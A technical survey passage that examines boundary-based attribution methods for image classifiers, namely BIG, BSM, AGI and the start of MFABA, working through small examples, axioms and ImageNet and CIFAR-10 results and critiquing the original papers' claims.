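In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off at a given input. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that inputs with the same neurons switched on form a region with flat sides. The network is linear inside each region, so any decision boundary there is a flat segment where two class scores tie. The full boundary consists of many such segments, each with its own normal vector.

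The gradient at the input only reflects the linear rule of the input's own region. Adding one ReLU to the small classifier shows how this can mislead:

$$z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2 - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9 - x_2).$$

At the input (1,1) the new ReLU is off, so the logit is still 1 and the gradient is still (2,1). That gradient is perpendicular to the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$, and the nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.8). But $x_2$ is below 0.9 there, so the ReLU is on. The true logit is −0.5, so the point lies on an extension of the boundary, not on the boundary itself.

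With the ReLU on, the rule becomes $z = 2x_1 + 6x_2 - 6.5$. The nearest real boundary point is (0.925, 0.775), and the normal vector there is (2,6). So the gradient at the input makes $x_1$ twice as important as $x_2$, while at the nearest boundary $x_2$ is three times as important as $x_1$.

Fromherz and colleagues encountered the same geometric problem when checking whether an input has any adversarial example within a set distance. Their algorithm projects the input onto the boundary of each nearby region. If the projected point falls outside the region and keeps the original class, the algorithm returns "unknown". Wang and colleagues think this situation is common, because attacks that recompute the gradient at every step usually beat the single-step attack. Their advantage would be surprising if the first gradient already pointed at the nearest boundary.

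### Proposition 1 and what it assumes

Proposition 1 states when the gradient at the input is a good substitute for the normal vector. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient and $\|\cdot\|$ for ordinary straight-line length. The gradient is $(\lambda,\delta)$-robust at $x$ if, for every point $x'$ within distance $\delta$ of $x$,

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x' - x\| .$$

Now let $x'$ be the closest boundary point, suppose it lies within $\delta$, and let $n$ be the normal vector there. Then

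$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\| .$$

Wang and colleagues compute $n$ as the gradient at $x'$, so they can prove the bound in one step by substituting the boundary point into the definition. The proposition therefore assumes most of what it concludes, namely that the gradient changes slowly all the way to the boundary.

In the classifier with the extra ReLU, the gradient jumps by 5 at a distance of 0.1, so $\lambda$ has to be at least 50. The boundary is 0.237 away, so the bound allows a difference of 11.9. The actual difference is 5, and the normal vector is only 6.3 long, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful here.

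With more than two classes, the boundary between classes $c$ and $j$ is where $f_c = f_j$, so its normal vector is the gradient of $f_c - f_j$. Wang and colleagues take the normal vector to be the gradient of $f_c$ alone, measured at the boundary, which can point in a different direction.

Robust training helps only if it makes $\lambda$ small enough. In a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show that the gradient changes by at most

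$$\sup|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\| .$$

In this case $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of $H$ times the squared length of the weight vector, so the gradient changes less when $H$ is less curved or the weights are smaller.

Bhusal and colleagues also trained networks on three image datasets. Adversarial training made the heatmaps more stable when they added noise to the picture, but it worsened a second measure of stability, which compares the change in the heatmap with the change in the network's output. For IG, this second score, where lower is better, rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on pictures of clothing and barely changed, from 5.56 to 5.60, on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet.

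Robust training also moves the boundary farther from the inputs. In the ImageNet experiments by Wang and colleagues, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they found was 0.548 for a standard network and 2.617 for a robust one. The bound multiplies $\lambda$ by this distance, so $\lambda$ has to fall almost fivefold to keep the bound unchanged.

Averaging a network's output over noisy copies of the input smooths the network with less computation. The smoothed network's gradient equals the average of the original network's gradients over those copies, which is what the attribution method SmoothGrad computes. For a one-layer network, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the gradients at the input and at the boundary, and the bound tightens as the noise increases. They found the same trend in a 50-layer network on 500 ImageNet images.

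### From one boundary point to a path

Without robust training or smoothing, the direct solution is to compute the gradient at the boundary. Let $c$ be the predicted class of $x$, and let $x'$ be the closest adversarial example, so that every point nearer to $x$ keeps class $c$. The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient of the class score at that point:

$$\mathrm{BSM}(x) = \nabla f_c(x').$$

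BSM captures only one boundary segment. Wang and colleagues call this its main limitation, because even a small network has numerous segments near an input. BIG therefore integrates along the straight line from the same point:

$$\mathrm{BIG}(x) = \mathrm{IG}(x;\, x').$$

The line usually passes through several of the network's linear regions, so the method averages their gradients, weighting each by the length of the line inside its region. In the classifier with the extra ReLU, the gradient is (2,6) along five ninths of the line from (0.925, 0.775) to (1,1) and (2,1) along the other four ninths. The average gradient is (2, 3.78). Multiplying by the distances moved, 0.075 and 0.225, gives scores of 0.15 and 0.85, which add up to the logit of 1.

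BIG inherits completeness from IG, so its scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$. In a multiclass model, $f_c(x')$ need not be zero, because at the boundary point $x'$ the predicted class only ties with another class.

Starting at the nearest boundary point $x'$ also keeps the line from crossing the boundary again, because every other point on the line is closer to the input than $x'$. When Morasso and colleagues started from a boundary point far from the input, the gradient along the line peaked twice, at the start and at the second crossing.

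Finding the exact nearest boundary point is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues approximate it by running three attacks and keeping the closest adversarial example:

- PGD, with a larger and larger allowed distance;
- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that flips the class;
- AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

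On a standard network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, adding the Carlini–Wagner attack to PGD cut the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120, so BIG had been starting more than three times too far away with PGD alone. On the standard ImageNet network, adding Carlini–Wagner made almost no difference, and AutoPGD didn't reduce the average distance on any network. All three attacks failed for more than a quarter of the images on that ImageNet network. When this happens, BIG starts from the last point that PGD reached.

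### How the meaning of "nearest" affects the scores

On the original small classifier, without the extra ReLU, BIG starts at (0.6, 0.8) and gives the input (1,1) the scores (0.8, 0.2). Their 4-to-1 ratio is that of the squared weights, because a feature with a larger weight has a steeper slope and also changes more along the shortest path to the boundary. BSM gives the normal vector, (2,1), so BIG exaggerates the difference between the features by comparison.

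In a linear classifier, the input's feature values affect only BIG's total attribution, not how it is split between the features. For the input (0,5), where the logit is 3, BIG gives 2.4 to $x_1$ and 0.6 to $x_2$. The ratio is again 4 to 1, even though $x_1$ is zero. IG with a baseline of (0,0) gives 0 and 5. The results differ because BIG measures the change in the logit along the shortest path out of the predicted class, while IG measures the change between the zero baseline and the input. Someone who wants to know which parts of *this* input mattered may find BIG's answer odd.

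Which boundary point is nearest also depends on how the user measures distance. Wang and colleagues use straight-line distance. If distance meant the largest change to any one feature, the nearest boundary point would be (⅔, ⅔) and the scores would be ⅔ and ⅓, proportional to the weights rather than to their squares.

The scores also depend on the units of each feature. Suppose someone records $x_1$ in units a tenth as large, so that its value becomes 10 and its weight 0.2. The classifier makes the same decisions, but the shortest path to the boundary now mainly changes $x_2$, and the scores become 0.04 and 0.96. IG gives the same scores in either unit as long as the user converts the baseline too. This is a minor problem for photographs, because pixels share a common scale, but it would be a serious one for a loan application that lists age in years and income in dollars.

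There can also be more than one nearest point. Wang and colleagues count symmetry among the advantages of BIG's straight path, and use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to show how a bent path can give all the credit to one of two interchangeable features. But BIG can do the same on a classifier built from their function, $z = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$. The boundary points (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) are equally close to the input (1, 1). Starting from the first gives all the credit to $x_1$, and starting from the second gives it all to $x_2$, so an arbitrary detail of the attack can decide which feature gets the credit. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because the two features have different values at the starting point.

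### How close IG and BIG are on robust networks

To test the link with robust training, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary attributions with their boundary versions on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. All the networks were ResNet-50s, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. The comparison includes Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), a related method that follows a curved path to an adversarial example. The numbers are average straight-line distances between two attributions of the same picture:

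| Network | Gradient and BSM | IG and BIG | IG and AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 17.07 | 13.52 |
| ImageNet, robust to a total change of 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, robust to 4/255 per pixel value | 2.25 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet, robust to 8/255 per pixel value | 1.61 | 1.45 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 31.22 | 28.20 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to a total change of 0.5 | 1.23 | 2.73 | 1.43 |

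The distance between IG and BIG falls from 17.07 to 0.69 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues conclude that plain IG on a robust network gives "effectively identical explanations" with much less computation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the distance between two attributions also shrinks when both attributions get smaller. If every gradient became twenty times smaller and kept its direction, the distance would fall by 95% with no improvement in alignment. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training does shrink gradients, as measured by the average sum of their absolute values, including in ResNet-50s on ImageNet.

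Wang and colleagues' conference slides also list the cosine distance between the gradient and BSM, which depends only on the angle between them and is zero when they point the same way. With robust training, this distance fell from 0.28 to 0.13 on ImageNet, or roughly from 44° to 30°, while the straight-line distance fell by 95%. On CIFAR-10, the cosine distance fell from 0.44 to 0.05. So robust training turns the gradient towards the boundary version, strongly on CIFAR-10 and moderately on ImageNet, but much of the fall in the table could be due to size rather than direction.

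Better alignment may not be the main reason robust networks have cleaner heatmaps, either. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) attributes the effect to networks being more robust to changes that make a picture unrealistic than to changes that keep it realistic. The paper shows that this keeps gradients close to the set of realistic images, which is why the gradients look meaningful to people.

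Lunk and colleagues offer a third explanation for one part of the effect, the sparseness of the maps. They prove, for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training, that training against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount favours gradients with a small sum of absolute values, which tends to push many entries to zero. In experiments, they found no similar gain in sparseness from training against attacks with a limit on the total change. Yet this second kind of training brought IG closest to BIG on ImageNet, which suggests that sparse heatmaps and alignment with the boundary have different causes.

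### Does BIG find the object?

Wang and colleagues then asked whether boundary attributions fall on the object in the picture. They used the same 1,500 ImageNet photographs, all correctly classified and each with a hand-drawn bounding box covering less than 80% of the picture. They scored every attribution in four ways, and higher is better on each:

- *Localisation* divides the number of positive pixels inside the box by the number of pixels that are in the box, positive, or both.
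- *Energy game* is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- *Positive percentage* is the positive attribution inside the box as a share of all attribution there, ignoring signs in the total.
- *Concentration* rewards attributions inside the box for being close to their centre of mass.

Each cell gives the standard network first and then the network that is robust to a total change of 3.0:

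| Method | Localisation | Energy game | Positive percentage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 4.01 / 4.32 |
| IG | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| Gradient | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
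| Gradient × input | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 3.94 / 4.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 3.93 / 4.34 |

BIG scores best in every column for both networks, except that it ties with AGI on localisation in the robust network and narrowly loses to SmoothGrad on the energy game in the standard one. BSM does no better than the plain gradient on the standard network, and Wang and colleagues take this as support for using more than one boundary segment.

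The most impressive column, positive percentage, is the weakest evidence. BIG never gives a negative score in a linear classifier, so it would get a perfect 1 on this measure even if the box were in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that BIG and AGI may have high positive percentage and concentration partly because of where they start. Both measures also ignore everything outside the box, so they can't penalise a method for highlighting the background.

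Localisation has a similar bias. If the box fills half of the picture, a map with random signs scores ⅓, because half of the pixels both inside and outside the box are positive. An all-positive map scores ½ without locating anything. Most methods in the table score between 0.33 and 0.35, about what random signs would give with boxes of that size, and BIG's tendency towards positive scores could raise its result above theirs.

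The energy game doesn't reward an attribution just for having positive scores, so it is probably the fairest of the four measures. On it, BIG beats IG by 0.04 on the standard network and by 0.09 on the robust one. The advantage is real, but it is larger on the robust network, where the two attributions are supposed to be nearly identical. The measure also has a weakness. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected a similar measure because a few pixels with extreme scores can dominate the sum, which is why plain gradient maps came out best on a ResNet-50.

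The published version of 2022 adds a test that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels in each picture and counts a success if the highlighted area overlaps the box by more than half. SmoothGrad was clearly the best method on the standard network, and BIG was the best on the robust one. Wang and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad explains a smoothed copy of the network, so it may be less faithful to the original. This defence is reasonable, but by making it they concede that finding the object and explaining the network are different things.

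The same version also tests BIG with PGD as the only attack. The scores stayed the same on the standard network and rose slightly on the robust one, where the energy game score went from 0.74 to 0.76. BIG's lead over AGI therefore doesn't come from using extra attacks.

A bounding box can't show what the network used. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if a network relied on something outside the object, the attribution with the lower score could be the better explanation. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that a method would do well on these tests if it always highlighted the foreground, whatever the network did.

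Wang and colleagues chose boxes to find out whether the network associates relevant features with the label. They acknowledge that many boxes missed relevant objects or were too large to isolate the relevant features.

### The black dog and the white dog

One example does test an attribution against the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues used a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the standard network labelled "Labrador retriever". IG with a black baseline gave positive scores to the white dog's body and both positive and negative scores to the black dog. BIG ranked the black dog first and the white dog second.

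The researchers then removed each dog in turn. Removing the black dog changed the network's prediction to "English foxhound", while removing the white dog left it as "Labrador retriever". On the altered pictures, IG with a black or a white baseline gave high scores to the area where the removed dog had been, while BIG highlighted the remaining dog.

This supports BIG over the black baseline for this photograph. But it is only one picture, and a black baseline gives little or no attribution to the black pixels of a dog, just as with the killer whale. The network may also have reacted to whatever replaced the removed dog.

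## Adversarial Gradient Integration: a curved path to an adversarial example

BIG starts from an adversarial example but keeps IG's straight path. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) instead follows the path that an attack takes between the input and an adversarial example. Pan, Li and Zhu introduced AGI in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (2021) to spare users from choosing a baseline and a path.

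The Adversarial Gradient Integration paper criticizes the usual advice that a baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, because a black image and an image of white noise both qualify and the advice gives no reason to prefer either. The paper considers an adversarial example better defined, because an attack can find one from the model and the input alone.

To find starting points, AGI runs a separate targeted attack for each of several other classes. Pan and colleagues rejected the alternative of lowering the predicted class's probability until all the classes tie, because that attack can't control where the lost probability goes, and most of it is likely to go to a single other class instead of spreading evenly.

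### Classification as a set of comparisons

Pan and colleagues treat classifying a picture as distinguishing the predicted class from each of the other classes. On this view, a network that labels a picture "koala" has distinguished it from a polecat, a roll of toilet tissue and every other class on its list. An explanation of the label can then combine explanations of these comparisons.

They support this view with a property of the softmax function. Write $f^t$ for the probability of the predicted class $t$ and $f^i$ for the probability of another class $i$, which they call a false class. The probabilities of all classes always add up to 1, so changing a feature can't change their total. The gradients therefore add up to zero, which gives

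$$\nabla f^t(x) = -\sum_{i \neq t} \nabla f^i(x).$$

For example, if brightening a pixel raises the probability of "koala" at a rate of 0.3, the combined probability of all the other classes must fall at the same rate. The identity holds for probabilities but not for logits, which have no fixed total.

### The two algorithms

The first algorithm explains why the model chose class $t$ over one false class $i$:

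1. Start at the input $x$, with a score of zero for every feature.
2. Compute the gradient of $f^i$ and choose the step $d = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f^i(x))$. Each feature will move by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction makes class $i$ more likely.
3. Compute the gradient of $f^t$ at the same point, and add $-\frac{\partial f^t(x)}{\partial x_j}\, d_j$ to the score of each feature $j$.
4. Move to $x + d$.
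5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model predicts class $i$, or until the number of steps reaches a limit $m$.

The amount added in step 3 is roughly how much of the fall in $f^t$ comes from moving feature $j$. The minus sign is needed because the attack moves from the input to the adversarial example, while the attribution describes the change in the opposite direction. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches the general path integral, with the adversarial example as the starting point and the attack's route as the path.

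The second algorithm picks $k$ false classes at random, runs the first algorithm for each, and adds up the scores. Each ImageNet picture has 999 false classes, too many to attack one by one. Pan and colleagues argue that a sample is enough because the comparisons overlap. For example, telling a Labrador from a cat takes much the same information as telling a shepherd dog from a cat.

In their experiments, Pan and colleagues sampled 20 classes and took at most 20 steps of size 0.05 towards each. Each step needs two gradients, so one picture needs up to 800, compared with the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for IG. One picture took about 15 seconds on a single graphics card, and Pan and colleagues say that running the attacks in parallel would bring this below one second.

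The mathematical definition of AGI uses steepest ascent, which moves each feature in proportion to its slope. Pan and colleagues' algorithm instead uses only the sign of each slope, as PGD does, to help the attack cross the decision boundary without getting stuck. Unlike PGD, the algorithm has no projection step, so only the step limit keeps the path near the input.

Because only the sign of $f^i$'s slope is used, the size of each contribution depends only on the slope of $f^t$. The contribution is positive if the two slopes have opposite signs and negative if they have the same sign.

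In a two-class model, the slopes always have opposite signs because $f^i = 1 - f^t$. Every contribution is then $\epsilon$ times the absolute slope, so AGI can't give any feature a negative score. BIG has the same limitation in a linear classifier, but AGI has it in every two-class model, linear or not.

### AGI on the small classifier

The small classifier $z = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ has one false class, the negative one. Both weights are positive, so every signed step lowers both features by the same amount. From the input (1,1), with steps of 0.1 and scores measured in the logit, AGI proceeds like this:

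| Steps taken | Point | Logit | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The attack stops at (0.6, 0.6), on the negative side of the boundary. The final scores of 0.8 and 0.4 add up to 1.2, which is the change in the logit from −0.2 to 1.

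BIG gave this input scores of 0.8 and 0.2, using a straight line to the nearest boundary point, (0.6, 0.8). Its scores split 4 to 1, in proportion to the squared weights, while AGI's split 2 to 1, in proportion to the weights themselves. The two methods differ because AGI's signed steps lead to a different endpoint. The path's shape doesn't cause the difference, since AGI's path is also straight here and the gradient is the same everywhere. Steepest ascent without signs would go straight to (0.6, 0.8) and, with small enough steps, give the same scores as BIG.

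Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest altered input that the model puts in the target class. The algorithm stops at the first point on its path that the model puts in that class, without searching for the closest one. Here that point is 0.57 from the input, although the boundary is only 0.45 away.

The step size affects the scores too. With steps of 0.05, the attack crosses the boundary after seven steps and the scores are 0.7 and 0.35. As the steps shrink further, the scores approach ⅔ and ⅓, which are the scores from the nearest boundary point when distance is measured as the largest change to any one feature. AGI in effect adopts this measure of distance by taking signs.

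Like BIG, AGI also depends on the units. When $x_1$ is measured in units a tenth as large, as in the BIG example, AGI with steps of 0.1 attributes 0.18 to $x_1$ and 0.9 to $x_2$.

AGI is defined on probabilities, and with them completeness holds only approximately. Over the same four steps of 0.1, the probability of the positive class falls by 0.281, from 0.731 to 0.450. The scores, 0.182 and 0.091, add up to 0.272. This is 3% short because the calculation treats the slope as constant during each step, and smaller steps would reduce the error.

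### From an identity at one point to a sum over many paths

Pan and colleagues use the softmax identity to connect AGI with IG. They assume that adding up the AGI scores for all false classes gives something equivalent to IG:

$$\sum_{i \neq t} \mathrm{AGI}_i \sim -\mathrm{IG}.$$

The minus sign appears to be a mistake. By the paper's definition, both sides describe a rise in $f^t$ from a starting point to the input, so they should normally have the same sign.

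A bigger problem is that the identity relates gradients at a single point. If all the false classes shared one path, the attributions for $f^t$ along it would equal minus the sum of the attributions for the false classes. But AGI takes a different path for each false class and integrates the gradient of $f^t$ along each one. It uses the gradients of the false classes only to steer the attacks and never adds them up, so the identity doesn't apply to its result.

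The small classifier shows that the assumption can't hold in general. It has only one false class, so the sum has a single term, (0.8, 0.4). IG gives (2, 1) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). AGI can't be equivalent to both, and the assumption doesn't specify which baseline to use.

The totals for AGI and IG don't match either. Suppose the predicted class of a picture has a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.05 at each of 20 adversarial examples. The AGI scores add up to 20 × 0.9 = 18, although a probability can't change by more than 1. Dividing the scores by 20 would fix the scale without changing the ranking of the pixels. AGI would then be an average over 20 starting points, similar in form to Expected Gradients, which seems a better description of it than an equivalence with IG.

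### Is the path straight in feature space?

Pan and colleagues' argument for a curved path begins with the network's last hidden layer, just before the class scores. They write $\varphi(x)$ for the values in that layer and call the space of these values the feature space. The network learns these features, unlike input features such as pixels.

The Adversarial Gradient Integration paper argues that a path should take no detours, because a detour could bring in information about other examples. IG takes the shortest path through pixel space, but the paper argues that the shortest path through feature space matters more, because the network separates the classes there. A straight line in feature space usually corresponds to a curve in pixel space.

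They find this curve using the fact that the last layer is usually linear. The logit of a class is $w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $w$ holds that class's weights. Its gradient with respect to $\varphi$ is $w$ everywhere, so steepest ascent in feature space follows a straight line. They claim that passing this gradient back through the network by the chain rule gives the corresponding path in pixel space.

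The chain rule doesn't support that last step. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the learned features with respect to the input. The gradient of the logit with respect to the input is $J^{\top}w$, so steepest ascent moves the input in that direction. A small movement of the input changes the learned features by $J$ times the movement, so the learned features move along

$$J J^{\top} w .$$

This is parallel to $w$ only in special cases, for example when $JJ^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

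For example, a network with learned features $\varphi = (x_1, 3x_2)$ and weights $w = (1,1)$ has the logit $x_1 + 3x_2$, so steepest ascent moves the input along (1,3). This moves the learned features along (1,9), far from the intended (1,1). To move them along (1,1), the input would have to move along (1,⅓).

In this example $J$ is constant, so the path through feature space is straight, though it points the wrong way. In a deep network $J$ changes from point to point, so the path can also bend.

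Signed steps change the direction again. In the example, they move the input along (1,1) and the learned features along (1,3). This is closer to the intended direction, but there is no reason to expect that in general. If the learned features are the inputs themselves, as in the small classifier, steepest ascent follows $w$ exactly, and taking signs pulls the path away from it.

The argument also uses logits, while the algorithm follows the gradient of a probability. With respect to $\varphi$, the gradient of $f^i$ is

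$$f^i\Big(w_i - \sum_k f^k w_k\Big),$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$. With two classes this always points the same way. With more, its direction changes as the probabilities change, so even steepest ascent carried out directly in feature space would generally follow a curve.

Pan and colleagues say that the last layer doesn't have to be linear, because steepest ascent works regardless. Steepest ascent may well still find an adversarial example without linearity, but their reason for calling the path straight depended on it. AGI's path may still be a good one, since it at least depends on the model, but the derivation doesn't establish that, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

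### Symmetry and the other axioms

A path that isn't straight can divide the credit unfairly between two interchangeable features. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between (0,0) and (1,1). If a path raises $x_2$ from 0 to 1 first and then $x_1$, the minimum stays at 0 while $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ gets no credit. The minimum then rises to 1 with $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. If the path raises the features in the opposite order, $x_2$ gets all of it.

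AGI can take such a path if the model has three or more classes. The predicted class's output may depend on the two features in the same way, but the attack follows the gradient of the false class, whose output can depend on them differently.

In a two-class model, this can't happen at points where the gradient exists. The two features in such a model are interchangeable for the false class too, so they have equal slopes when their values are equal. Every step moves them by the same amount, and they get the same score.

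The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where $x_1 = x_2$, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks the tie. Suppose the classifier is $z = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.5$, the input is (1,1) and the attack takes steps of 0.2. If the software favours $x_1$, the attack lowers $x_1$ first. That makes $x_1$ the smaller value, so the attack keeps lowering it and ends at (0.4, 1). The attributions for the logit are then 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. As with BIG, this result doesn't technically violate the symmetry axiom.

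The 2017 claim that only straight paths preserve symmetry is false, so it doesn't count against methods with curved paths. Lerma and Lucas give a more exact condition for paths on which each feature moves in only one direction. Two features that start with equal values and end with equal values get equal scores for every function that treats them alike if, and only if, their values are equal all along the path. The two can speed up and slow down together while other features move differently, so the path can curve.

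Lerma and Lucas show that, for the function $x_1x_2$ on a path from (0,0) to (1,1), the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line gives ½ to each. The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$, because $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$ between the endpoints.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried to repair the claim with a stronger version of symmetry, which also covers features with different values. It requires that swapping two interchangeable features in both the input and the baseline swaps their scores. Other paths besides the straight line also satisfy this requirement. For example, a path can go from (1,0) to (2,0) and then to (2,1), as long as the path from (0,1) to (1,2) is its mirror image.

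They also point out that the requirement about units in their uniqueness theorem forces a path to keep the same shape, apart from stretching, for every input and baseline. AGI's path does not keep the same shape, and AGI's scores change with the units.

These theorems are about paths that depend only on the two endpoints, but AGI's path also depends on the model. AGI therefore loses another property of IG, linearity. If a model's output is the average of two other models' outputs, its IG scores are the average of theirs. Its AGI scores generally aren't, because the attack follows a different path for each model.

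Pan and colleagues argue that AGI satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness because it is a path integral. Implementation invariance holds as long as the settings and sampled classes stay the same, since the algorithm uses only the model's outputs and gradients. Completeness holds approximately for each false class.

Sensitivity can fail because the path need not be monotone, although Lundstrom and colleagues require it to be. Signed steps can raise a pixel and later lower it. For example, suppose the function is $x_1(1 - x_2)$ and the path goes from (0,0) to (0,1), then to (1,1), and then to the input (1,0). The endpoints differ only in $x_1$, and the function rises from 0 to 1. But $x_1$ changes only while $x_2$ is 1, when changing $x_1$ has no effect on the function, so $x_1$ receives an attribution of 0 and $x_2$ receives all the credit despite having the same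 value at both endpoints.

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, list AGI among several modifications of IG and note that nobody has proved that any of them satisfies new axioms. Their own method shows that bent paths can still be fair. It moves the features from baseline to input one group at a time and averages the scores over every possible order. They prove that this average satisfies eight axioms, including symmetry, linearity and sensitivity.

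For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with one feature per group, there are two possible orders, and averaging over them gives each feature ½. AGI also combines several paths, but the paths to 20 random classes aren't mirror images of each other, so their biases may not cancel. The averaging method avoids this problem, but the user still has to choose a baseline.

### Results on ImageNet

Pan and colleagues compared AGI with the plain gradient and with IG from a black baseline. They measured insertion and deletion scores on 1,000 ImageNet test images, using two standard image classifiers:

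| Score and network | IG | Plain gradient | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, Inception-v3 | 0.294 | 0.537 | 0.561 |
| Insertion, ResNet-152 | 0.262 | 0.407 | 0.503 |
| Deletion, Inception-v3 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Deletion, ResNet-152 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.060 |

AGI has the best insertion score on both networks and beats IG by a wide margin. But on Inception-v3 it beats the plain gradient by only 0.024, while computing up to 800 gradients instead of one. With a single sampled class, it scores 0.408, which is below the plain gradient. AGI's lead over IG reflects IG's black baseline at least as much as it reflects AGI itself.

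AGI also has the worst deletion score on both networks, and on ResNet-152 its score is twice IG's. Pan and colleagues argue that very small deletion scores are less informative, because deleting a few pixels can fool a network in the same way as an adversarial attack. This caution is fair, but only half of the table supports the paper's conclusion that AGI "significantly outperforms" its competitors.

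The insertion test may also favour AGI. Pan and colleagues added pixels to a blank image, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had started from a blurred copy of the picture. Scattered pixels on a blank image give a classifier little to recognise, so a heatmap that highlights connected areas probably has an advantage. Pan and colleagues describe AGI's heatmaps as concentrated on the object and IG's as scattered.

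They give two reasons for this difference. One is that IG's black baseline hides dark objects. In a photograph of an Indian elephant, AGI highlighted the shaded body and IG didn't. AGI has an advantage here because a signed step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient equally far, whether the pixel is black or bright.

The other reason is the path. Pan and colleagues tested its effect by integrating along straight lines from the same adversarial examples to the input. The heatmaps became more scattered, and the paper concludes that an unsuitable path can cause this.

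The test isolates the path well, but the paper reports only example heatmaps and no scores for the straight version. The straight version could also look sparser for a simpler reason than the shape of feature space. If a pixel takes three steps up and three steps down, it ends where it started, so a straight line gives it a score of zero, while the attack's own path can give it credit for all six steps. This would make the straight version look sparser whether or not the curved path describes the network better.

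BIG scores higher than AGI on the energy game with a straight path, which is also evidence against needing a curved one. But the two methods also have different endpoints, so this doesn't show which path is better.

AGI's most distinctive use is to explain one comparison at a time. Pan and colleagues ran the attack from a photograph of a koala on a tree towards two different false classes. The heatmap highlighted only the koala when the false class was "toilet tissue", but also part of the tree trunk when it was "polecat". They reason that koalas live in trees and polecats don't, so the trunk helps to tell them apart.

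This explanation is plausible, and it is the kind Shih and colleagues wanted from realistic baselines of another class. But it comes from a single image, and Pan and colleagues didn't check whether removing the trunk would make "polecat" more likely. The scores also measure changes only in the probability of "koala". Some of the probability lost along the path can go to a third class, so the heatmap isn't purely a comparison of koalas with polecats.

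Finally, they ran two sanity checks, randomising the network's weights in one and the labels in the other. In their example, AGI's heatmap changed in both checks, as it should. Guided backpropagation, an older method that passes back only positive gradients, produced much the same heatmap with randomised labels. The checks can expose a method that merely detects edges, but passing them is only a minimum requirement.

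Pan later became less confident that AGI had solved the problem of choosing a path. In the doctoral dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*, Pan (2022) wrote that IG and AGI are less stable because their baselines are arbitrary and their integration paths aren't unique, which leads to conflicting explanations. Pan's next method, Negative Flux Aggregation, uses neither a baseline nor a path. It combines gradients from the points on a sphere around the input where the gradients point inwards, but the user still has to choose the sphere's radius.

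## MFABA: reusing the steps of an untargeted attack

More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution (*MFABA*; Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) runs a single untargeted attack and builds the attribution from gradients that the attack has to compute anyway. It usually needs about ten gradients for one picture, while AGI can need 800.

The attack starts at the input $x_0$:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and store it.
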